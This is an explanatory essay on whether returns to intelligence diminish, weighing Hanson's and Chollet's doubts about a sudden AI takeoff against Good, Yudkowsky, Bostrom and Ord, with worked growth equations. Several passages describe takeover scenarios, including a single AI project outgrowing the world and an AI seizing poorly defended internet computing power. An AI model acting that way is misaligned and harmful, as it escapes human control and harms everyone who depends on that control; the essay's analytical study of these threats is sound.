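# Do returns to intelligence diminish? Robin Hanson, François Chollet and the case against a sudden AI takeoff

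## What would it mean for returns to intelligence to diminish?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because each AI system helps to design a better successor. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become less remote now that AI companies use their own systems for research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the work of building the next one.

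People have long disagreed about whether an AI takeoff would be sudden. Robin Hanson, an economist, and François Chollet, an AI researcher, are two of the best-known doubters. Their reasons differ, but much of the dispute with each of them is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more of some outcome a given increase in cognitive ability brings. Returns diminish when each equal step up in ability adds less than the step before. This definition is hard to apply because there are several outcomes one could measure, and nobody has settled what counts as an equal step.

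### The step missing from Good's argument

The original argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

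Part of Good's conclusion follows from his definition, since a machine that far surpasses every human has left human intelligence behind before it designs anything. Repeated designing is supposed to add the explosion, but that requires more than the premises Good stated. Even if a better designer can build a better machine, the new machine may be only slightly better, or may take a long time to arrive.

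Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% more able than itself, the successor builds one 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, as in Good's argument, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Suppose instead that every round adds 10%. Fifty rounds then multiply ability about 117 times, which looks much more like an explosion if the rounds are short. If each round takes ten years, that growth takes five centuries. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), but his argument doesn't imply that date or any other.

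In an earlier version, Good (1962) did make a claim about returns. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, he thought, one could probably build the equivalent of a baby, and then a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better". This amounts to claiming that returns are steep near the human level, where a little more spending produces much more intelligence. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and the famous paragraph of 1965 does not include it. Good also expected a slightly different result in 1962, an "explosive development in science" rather than an explosion in the ability of machines.

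### Three relations under one name

People who argue about returns to intelligence often run together three relations that can behave quite differently.

Practical returns are the extra results, such as income, discoveries or victories, that a more able system gets in the world. In some places they clearly run out. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will draw, and a superintelligent player could do no better against either of them. Ord makes a similar point that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game and might fail to predict some chaotic systems.

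Research output may also rise by less than ability does. Researchers spend part of their time thinking and part waiting for experiments to finish. If a system twice as able as its predecessor designs better experiments, but each one still takes a month to run, it may well produce less than twice as much research. The experiments have become a bottleneck, an input that limits output when the other inputs grow and it does not.

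Finally, research findings have to make the system more capable. Findings could arrive at a steady rate while each one adds less than the last, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Each finding could also add more than the last for a while, if a new method allows a range of improvements that nobody could have tried before.

Reinvestment returns are how much further improvement in AI one gets by applying AI ability to AI research. They depend on how ability affects research output and how that output affects the next system. An intelligence explosion depends on reinvestment returns, while what an AI could then do to the world depends on practical returns, and either can be high while the other is low. Self-improvement might stall at 20% above the best human, and that margin might still be enough to win nearly every contest in bond trading. Or ability might climb a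 thousandfold, on whatever measure one chooses, while forecasts of the weather three months ahead barely improve. Showing that returns diminish in one of these relations therefore doesn't show that they diminish in the others.

### How Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom posed the question

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the central question. These returns are the amount of cognitive labour an AI gets back when it puts its own cognitive labour into making larger, faster or better-designed minds. He illustrated the idea with the multiplication factor of a pile of uranium, which is roughly the number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. The reaction grows if this factor is above one and dies away if it is below one.

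Yudkowsky sketched a case for each possibility. In the case he called the fizzle, a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only something like log(w). Reinvesting that return achieves almost nothing. If w is 1,000, using the natural logarithm, the first return is 6.908, the next is 6.915, and later returns stay at about 6.915. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy. In the combustion, the factor is slightly above one and AI joins the steady compound growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the explosion, the factor is far above one and the returns come quickly. The argument for this case is that people have never been able to reinvest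 the gains from farming or science in bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

The reactor example also shows why "how much" and "how soon" need separate answers. The first man-made pile to go critical, in Chicago in December 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 and doubled its neutron output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same factor, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky added that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy.

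The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated Good's missing premise in his proportionality thesis (2010), which says that increases in intelligence always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) includes it among the definitions it collects. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% better than its designer can build something 10% better than itself, and ability multiplies 117 times in fifty rounds. Without it, the gains could just as well stop at 21%, which is equally consistent with everything Good wrote. The thesis does not specify how long a round takes, and the word "proportionate" presupposes a scale for comparing the increases.

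In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* explain that optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Neither quantity has a unit, so the equation is more a way of sorting considerations than a theory, but it helps show what an intelligence explosion requires. As AI systems take over the research, optimisation power rises with their ability, and the outcome depends on whether recalcitrance rises faster.

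### What the feedback exponent does

Economists often describe such a loop with one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent, p, determines how the speed changes as A grows. Each doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^p, which is about 1.4 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1, and about 2.8 when p is 1.5. Bostrom's ratio can be written in this form. If AI does all the research and optimisation power rises in proportion to A, then p is 1 when recalcitrance is constant and 0.5 when recalcitrance grows with the square root of A.

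Suppose k is 1 per year, A starts at 1, and t is measured in years. When p is 1, A = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other p, A = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)).

| p | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – |

When p is 0.5, returns diminish in the sense that the growth rate falls, from 100% a year at the start to about 17% a year by the end of the decade. By then the system is still 36 times as able as it was at the start. Even at p = −1, where every gain makes the next one slower in absolute terms, ability never stops rising, although it takes about 650 years to reach the same level. Diminishing returns therefore don't imply that ability levels off. That would require a ceiling, which has to be argued for separately.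 Ord lists several candidates, including the limits of silicon chips and gaps in the available training data.

In the row for p = 1.5, A reaches 400 after 1.9 years and goes to infinity at two, which is absurd if taken literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would do this, and researchers generally expect the model to stop fitting before then. One reason is that each trip round the loop takes some time, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to shrink to zero. Some economists reserve "explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, but most people in the debate use the word more loosely, for any very rapid rise that the loop drives.

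Over any period that people plan for, k can matter just as much as the exponent, which attracts most of the attention. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without causing a wealth explosion for its owner. In that case p = 1 and k is about 0.01, so the money doubles roughly every seventy years. With p = 0.5, which means diminishing returns, and k = 100, ability passes 2,600 within the first year. Ord gives a less extreme example: if AI made research go ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year, and with it many of the dangers.

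Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, asked what difference between money and intelligence could make an abrupt explosion of intelligence plausible when invested money grows steadily. Money also feeds back on itself, so the usual answer, that intelligence does, doesn't explain the difference. In the equation, the difference has to be in k or p. One participant answered that using intelligence to improve one's own cognitive architecture is an entirely new field of investment. That may be right, but it is only a reason to expect values different from those in finance, and those values would still have to be estimated.

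Returns to intelligence are hard to guess from one part of the loop, because p depends on both how productive the researchers are and how difficult the research is. Suppose each doubling of ability triples research output but also makes each further unit of improvement require twice as much research. The speed of improvement then rises by half with each doubling, so p is about 0.6. Someone who studied only the researchers would see increasing returns and expect runaway growth, while someone who studied only the rising difficulty would expect progress to become very slow. Together, the two effects produce growth that is steady and large but decelerating.

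### The problem of scale

All of this assumes that "twice as able" means something. Doubling is well defined for money, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can turn diminishing returns into increasing ones.

The difficulty arises even in chess, which has an unusually good measure of ability. The Elo rating, the points system that ranks players, is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the strength that determines a player's odds of beating an opponent. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves and gains 100 points every year, its Elo rating rises linearly, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, from even to ten to one after four years, a hundred to one after eight and a thousand to one after twelve. Ord observes that papers reporting linear progress in chess AI could just as well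 have reported exponential progress from the same games.

The exponent p depends on the scale used to measure the machine. If A grows exponentially, p is 1. The logarithm of A for the same machine then grows by a constant amount each year, so p is 0 on that scale. A claim that returns to intelligence diminish is therefore incomplete until its author names the scale, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one.

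Some conclusions about growth don't depend on the scale used. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so the threshold for infinite growth is the same on both scales. But this holds only when each measure grows without bound whenever the other does. Ord gives reliability as a counterexample. A system that gets 99% of tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks, one at 99.9% fails once in a thousand, and one at 100% never fails. As accuracy approaches 100%, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers rises by less than one point from where it was at 99%.

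Practical returns can be partly assessed without putting a number on intelligence, by comparing particular systems on outcomes people care about anyway, such as income, games won or the cost of finishing a job. Reinvestment returns are harder to assess because ability is both the input and the output of the loop. Many recent economic models replace ability with the efficiency with which an AI uses computing power, which is at least measurable. Ord notes that these models then describe an explosion of efficiency, not strictly of intelligence. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

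### Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more able. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output instead. By his definition, which Cunningham quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff in this sense could be an upheaval without precedent in economic history. In general use, a fast takeoff is one too quick for others to respond to, which usually means days to months.

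A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chose to. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating others can also require much more than the power to destroy them, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

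A fast takeoff does not automatically give anyone such an advantage. If several projects follow the same curve, the advantage depends on the gap between them, which depends heavily on the exponent p. Suppose two projects follow the curves of the worked example, one three months behind the other. With p at 0.5, the leader is about 4% more able after ten years. With p at 1, it is always 28% more able. With p at 1.5, it is twelve times as able as its rival after 1.9 years. Whether that would let it dominate anyone depends on practical returns, which the equation does not describe.

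## Why does Robin Hanson doubt that one AI project could suddenly pull ahead?

Hanson doubts that there will be a local explosion, in which one small project quickly outgrows the rest of the world. He has long found it plausible, though, that machines will end up better than people at almost every mental task, and he agrees that an economy run on AI could grow faster than today's.

Hanson described the scenario most exactly in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He thought it looked like "a super-villain comic book plot". In the scenario, a small team with one AI system starts out with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big improvement in the system's overall design, then works with the AI to find several related improvements. Soon the AI is better at innovating, or at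 stealing, than everyone else put together, including all the other AIs. It uses what it gains to grow until it takes over the world, all within days to months.

If an AI project started with a millionth of the capability of the rest of the world, it would have to double its capability about twenty times to catch up. Doing that in three months would mean doubling every four and a half days, even if the rest of the world stood still. If AI were also speeding up everyone else, it would be harder for one project to pull ahead. For example, if the rest of the world doubled its capability every month, the project would need about 23 doublings in the same three months.

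Hanson pressed this point in 2014, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that better software may well make it easier to write better software, but if that feedback is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, the project gains little on the world. The feedback equation strengthens his point, because when p is above 1, whoever has more ability also grows proportionally faster. With p at 1.5 and the same k for both, a project with a millionth of the world's ability would grow at a thousandth of the world's rate and fall further behind. To catch up, it would need a far larger k, so it would have to know something very valuable that nobody else knows.

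Hanson is still not optimistic that people will stay in charge. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania writes that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually conquer the earth, and that the planet's future rulers are unlikely to be much like us. Hanson took a similar line in a reply to a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The reply, reproduced in the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, contains no argument against a local explosion. In it, Hanson claims that faster change of any kind lets people live to see descendants who have more power and different values, and that it hardly matters whether those descendants are biological or machines. He objects to the remedy, in which the first successful team would have to adopt good values and then stop every other team, because it would require a concentration of power that he distrusts.

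### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden local leap in an AI's ability.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in loops, and when the loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly. These bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start such a burst, keep the improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would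 convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation as big as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. But if it had one bigger than farming, he saw no reason why the effect should be smaller than farming's.

Hanson's real-life example of an UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he then led a team devoted to doing that. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had seen. It is hard to think of a small group with a better head start on a more important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because most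 tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought human brains took over and Engelbart didn't because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs should build on past wins any faster than human teams with tools do. Yudkowsky seems to have the better argument here. Engelbart's tools helped his researchers but didn't improve the researchers themselves, so his failure is weak evidence about a process that produces better researchers. It does show that a team can have the right ideas decades early and still be unable to do much with them alone.

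History is also more mixed than the UberTool story suggests. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, an extremely unequal outcome. Farming and industry spread their gains much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He could not recall any case in which a small team suddenly gained outsized power from tools that improved one another. In 2014 he compared people who expect this to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who imagines a blacksmith forging an "industry" and waving it about in the town square.

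### How lumpy is innovation?

A local explosion requires one project to make an enormous advance before anyone else does, so its likelihood depends heavily on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. In the 2008 exchange, Hanson listed factors that make the winner of a competition much better than the runner-up, including whether quality depends on a few crucial choices.

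Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scored the book's predictions. Hanson thought powerful insights about architecture were rare. He expected insights to follow something like a power law, with a great many small ones and an occasional large one.

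Hanson's evidence comes mostly from outside AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he pointed out that the speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. He also said that academic citations are distributed in much the same way in every field, and that the most cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations.

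The evidence from citations is weak. A citation shows only that another researcher mentioned a paper, which may have little to do with how much the paper improved anything. And even if most innovations are small, AI could still have one very large one. Hanson's better reason for expecting smooth progress is that big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work. A team that finds the big idea first still has to find the smaller ones, which gives its rivals time to hear about the big one.

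Lumpiness also affects how much warning there would be. Hanson told AI Impacts that if human-level AI were on average two centuries away and came as a single discovery, there would be a half per cent chance of it next year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something now. If it requires a great many steps, the date is much less uncertain, and people who are halfway through them can be fairly confident that they won't finish in five years. He believed at the time that human-level AI was at least a century off.

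### Content and architecture

Hanson thinks the small innovations would consist of content, by which he means the knowledge, skills and specialised methods that a system or a society has built up. He had worked as an AI researcher for nine years and said he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with another. He thought getting many details right mattered far more in big systems.

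At Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that humans overtook species with millions of years' head start because humans had a better brain architecture. Hanson attributes much of humans' lead to the sharing of culture. He imagined giving some people a better brain architecture and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. The rest of us would still outcompete them, he said, because we have a vastly larger base of culture to draw on.

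Hanson's preference for content led him into one clear mistake, his admiration for Cyc. In that project, people typed facts about the world into a huge database by hand, for instance by linking "Bob" to "engineer" with the relation "works as". Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He argued that if someone replaced all its English words with random symbols, very little would remain that it could be said to know, whereas a chess program would play exactly as well after the same change. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Yudkowsky on this without much hesitation, and by 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. Cyc's failure shows that Hanson was a poor judge of how AI would acquire its content, but content could still be important, since people might have been putting the right sort of thing in by the wrong method.

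Some of the fifteen short arguments in *The Age of Em* directly concern returns to intelligence. Hanson claims that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. He also notes that cleverer people earn only modestly more, so anyone who expects a local intelligence explosion must assume that wages badly understate what cleverness contributes to innovation. If he is right, an AI somewhat smarter than its rivals would do only somewhat better research. But he covers each claim in about one line. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites are much less emphatic than he is. Muehlhauser, who counts Hanson among the most informed critics of a local explosion, said he definitely agreed with the complaint.

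### Is there one thing to improve?

Hanson also suspects that the word "intelligence" misleads people. For him it means being good, on average, at many mental tasks. A brain does these tasks with a large number of specialised modules, and most tasks use many modules at once. This overlap alone would make people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, even if the quality of each module varied independently. A common factor in test scores therefore doesn't prove that there is a common mechanism, and without one, an inventor couldn't improve everything by improving a single thing.

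In June 2011 he turned this into a parody called "The Betterness Explosion". Cups of tea, cars and planets can all be better or worse, but nobody concludes that someone could discover a general theory of betterness and use it to improve them all at once. One annoyed reader called the comparison ridiculous, because people have proposed mechanisms for intelligence but nobody has proposed a shared mechanism behind good tea and good cars.

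*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, answers this kind of objection by arguing that concepts in general are bundles of useful correlations. When we say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, we predict that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and weightlifting, and we don't need to assume an essence of Strength. The post argues that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea even if intelligence is only a bundle of this kind.

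That seems right as far as coherence goes, but it doesn't settle the matter, because abilities can be correlated even if there is no practical way to raise them all together. We find out whether such a way exists by building AI systems, and in 2008 neither man had much evidence to draw on.

### Would the innovations stay inside one project?

Even if one team makes a large discovery, Hanson expects others to copy it or buy it. Innovators usually sell access to their discoveries to fund further work. A project that keeps its methods secret gives up that income, and it also has to do for itself what other firms get from suppliers. Several items on his 2008 list concern how gains spread between firms, including leaks of information, shared technical standards, and firms that need each other's products, so that a supplier gains when its customer succeeds.

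Yudkowsky expected much less to spread. The AI designs he saw at conferences in 2008 had so little in common that he could hardly imagine two of them trading what they had learned. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts on first seeing an apple, and would effectively think in different languages from then on. An AI that improved its own code would find it hard to sell the improvement to an AI with different code, so the gains would stay with the first AI and compound. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many different styles and then converge, which would make sharing easier.

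Hanson was right about shared designs. Most leading systems now use neural networks, very often of the same kind, the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that an improvement to the transformer would help with speech, images and text, and that engineers routinely adapt what one network has learned to another job. The post counts both predictions about sharing in Hanson's favor.

Several readers objected to the post's verdict on learned content, and Yudkowsky does seem closer to the truth on this than the post allows. One language model can train on another's written output, but it has no obvious way to absorb the other's internal concepts, and developers often throw an old model away and train the next from scratch. For a local explosion, though, training methods matter more than learned content. A rival who learns how the leader trained its model can train one too, if it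 has the computers.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI could take over the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. Leaks wouldn't prevent this, because many people can use the same design at once but not the same computer. Hanson's own description of the scenario includes theft, and his main reply is that everyone else would be working to protect themselves, with AIs of their own. Whether they would succeed depends on the state of computer security at the time, which can't be judged from the history of locomotives.

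### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, the strongest version so far of its program for playing the board game Go. Many people thought it was relevant to the debate. Earlier versions had trained on the games of human experts. They used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and both fed into a search that played out possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, with no hand-designed features and no human games.

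The program learned by playing against itself. At each turn, it used the network to search ahead, which produced better moves than the network would have produced alone. Training then adjusted the network to favour those moves and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Running on four of Google's specialised chips, the program surpassed the best human players after three days.

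Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and taught to their children, and it played better without it. That would be unexpected if accumulated content were the main obstacle to rapid gains. A single laboratory had also built the program with a fairly simple design, whereas Hanson's view had led Yudkowsky to expect a need for many components from many specialised companies. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting, although the program hadn't been redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

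Yudkowsky knew the obvious objection, that Go is a closed world in which a program can produce all the experience it needs. He replied that people had the same closed world to practise in and still took centuries. Hanson's defenders could now say that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn however fast you think, and that no AI could absorb quickly from us. If that was their new assumption, Yudkowsky wanted them to write it down and watch for signs that it was false.

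Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was another example of something computer science has long had: simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists at superhuman speed, and linear regression, a simple statistical method, makes superhuman predictions from a few lines of algebra. AlphaGo Zero was an excellent new tool, and he had never claimed that there would be no more. But most real problems, he argued, require complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. He could infer very little from one more simple tool about whether the next would be the last one needed. He still wanted to know how one system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

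Hanson conceded that if a handful of simple tools turned out to be enough for nearly everything, the team that found the last one might gain an enormous advantage. He didn't believe so few would be enough, but said neither view could easily be proved wrong. Two years later he called AlphaGo a lump, but not an unusual one compared with others in the previous seventy years of computing.

Hanson was right that a victory at Go does not test a claim about the whole economy. But he didn't seem to notice a problem with his answer. If each new tool counts as just one more tool, it's hard to see what result short of a local explosion could count against his view. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view suggested that a fairer test would be whether AI systems keep becoming more capable over the long run without becoming more complicated.

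### Which side do language models favour?

Large language models nearly provide that test. Developers train them to predict text, and the same network can then translate, write computer programs and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky has since claimed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did more with a simpler design than even he had argued for. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear statement of that prediction in the book. Yudkowsky had instead said that an AI as good as people at something like biological research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs too.

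Even so, Hanson's argument has held up less well. In 2014 he argued that a broadly capable system probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a project would have to improve about that many to leave the world behind. He thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. Language models may well contain something like modules, but nobody had to invent them one at a time, because a single training run improves performance on many tasks at once. That looks quite like the general lever he mocked in his parody.

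Hanson, however, would have expected the training run to cost as much as it did, and Yudkowsky would not. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as good as a human one could probably run on a desktop computer of the day, or possibly one from 1996. Hanson thought AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This fairly describes AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012 by running a much larger version of an old idea on graphics chips. For the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

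Language models also depend on content, absorbing a substantial fraction of everything people have written, and developers take great care over the mix of training data. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people as working on data, more than it lists for the architecture. AlphaGo Zero managed without human knowledge, but it may have been unusual even among game-playing programs, since DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. Hanson had expected AI to depend on our accumulated knowledge, but he had not expected that a simple method could absorb so much of it so quickly. Yudkowsky had at least asked why an AI shouldn't be able to do this.

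It is harder to say whether progress took a few insights or many. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which seems to fit Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements. One could also argue that most of the progress came from a few ideas, chiefly the transformer, and that the small improvements and the money came afterwards.

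*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's predictions did a little better overall. One reader proposed a split that seems fairer: Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Hanson thought and would have very general architectures, while Hanson was right about computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

A team with tiny resources now looks much less likely to pull ahead than it did in 2008, because it couldn't pay for the training. But the developers who can pay are not tiny, and much of Hanson's scepticism about a local explosion depended on how much a small project would have to improve. A project that begins with a tenth of the capability of the rest of the world needs a little over three doublings to draw level, not twenty. Given the same three months, it could take almost four weeks over each. Hanson's points about leaks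 and competitors still apply to such a project, but the comparison with a blacksmith in the town square is no longer very useful.

### Has Hanson changed his mind?

In May 2022, when supporters of the idea were urging him to reconsider, Hanson published *Foom Update*. He accepted that recent AI systems were impressive both in their performance and in the range of tasks they could handle. He also accepted that they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", although not obviously more than earlier AI had. But he saw nothing in them that made it more likely that one project would suddenly pull ahead. The systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and the best was not much better than the second or third best. He still considered such a takeoff, or "foom", possible but unlikely, and he regarded all of this as weak evidence either way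 because he thought AI more capable than people was still a long way off.

He held the same position in 2023. In *What are reasonable AI fears* he broke the scenario into very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. He called each of them "quite rare", which implies that all three together are much rarer still. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the first two may well go together, since an AI able to improve itself would probably produce both. If so, they can't be treated as independent.

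Hanson does expect an upheaval. In a recap of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he forecasts that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it will double every few months. That would be a fast change, though slower than a takeover in weeks, and he forecasts it for the whole economy rather than for one project.

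His estimate of the chance of a local explosion hardly changed from 2008 to 2023, despite AlphaGo and the first years of language models. The remark about self-improvement is now the weakest part of the 2022 argument. It described AI reasonably well at the time, but the leading companies now use their systems in their own research. Hanson could reply that several companies are doing this at once, as he always said they would.

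## How fast would the economy grow in Hanson's own models?

Hanson doubts there will be a local explosion, but he doesn't have the same doubts about fast growth in general. He estimates that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. In one of two papers he began in 1998, it ends up doubling every year and a half, and in the other, every couple of weeks. The papers use quite different methods, and only the first explains what would cause the speed-up.

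### Machines that do people's jobs

Economists have recognised since at least David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to replace workers could drastically affect wages. Yet machines have mostly raised the demand for skilled workers. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried to show how both could be true. Different jobs complement one another, so cheaper record-keeping in a hospital can make it worth hiring more nurses, but a machine that can do nursing competes with them.

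His simplest model has one equation for what the world produces:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is the rate of output and A is the general level of technology (in the feedback equation, A was the ability of an AI). L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents are elasticities, so if α is 0.25, 1% more labour adds about 0.25% to output. Labour can come from humans, H, or from machines intelligent enough to replace them, U, so L = H + U. Output that people don't consume pays for more capital. A machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer, and that price keeps falling.

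While computers are expensive, a machine worker would cost more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Human wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Eventually computers become cheap enough for machine workers to pay for themselves, and investors keep building them until the next one would earn no more than an ordinary computer. From then on, machines and humans doing the same work earn the same wage, which falls along with the price of computers.

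Hanson chose numbers that he considered conservative. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with the human population growing by 1.5% a year and technology improving by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Growth before and after machine workers arrive is then:

- Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year
- After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

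Output goes from doubling every 16 years to every 18 months. The paper's figure for the second growth rate is 45%, which matches the formula, though people sometimes round it to 40%.

The growth rate jumps for two reasons. First, falling computer prices used to help only the small part of production that ordinary computers did, with an exponent of 0.02. Now they also make labour cheaper, and the exponent is 0.27. Second, the divisor changes. It reflects how extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output again. Human labour limits this process because its supply doesn't grow with investment. Once investors can buy labour like any other equipment, each initial gain is multiplied by about 4.3 instead of 2.1.

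Growth in these equations comes from the rising number of machine workers, not from machines being abler than people. With output growing at 45% a year and wages falling at 35%, the machine workforce grows at about 80% a year and doubles roughly every ten months. Hanson calls this a population explosion of intelligences. In this model, growth would speed up tenfold even if intelligence above the human level had no practical returns.

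The workers might be AI programs or what the paper calls uploads, computer simulations of the connections in particular human brains. Hanson later called them ems, short for emulations, and *The Age of Em* is about an economy that runs on them. An em fits the model well because it needn't think better than the person it copies. Owners make another copy whenever its wages would cover its cost, and the copies compete for work. The result is much like Malthus's picture of a population that grows until its members are poor. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a human needs to live on if machines cost less to keep running.

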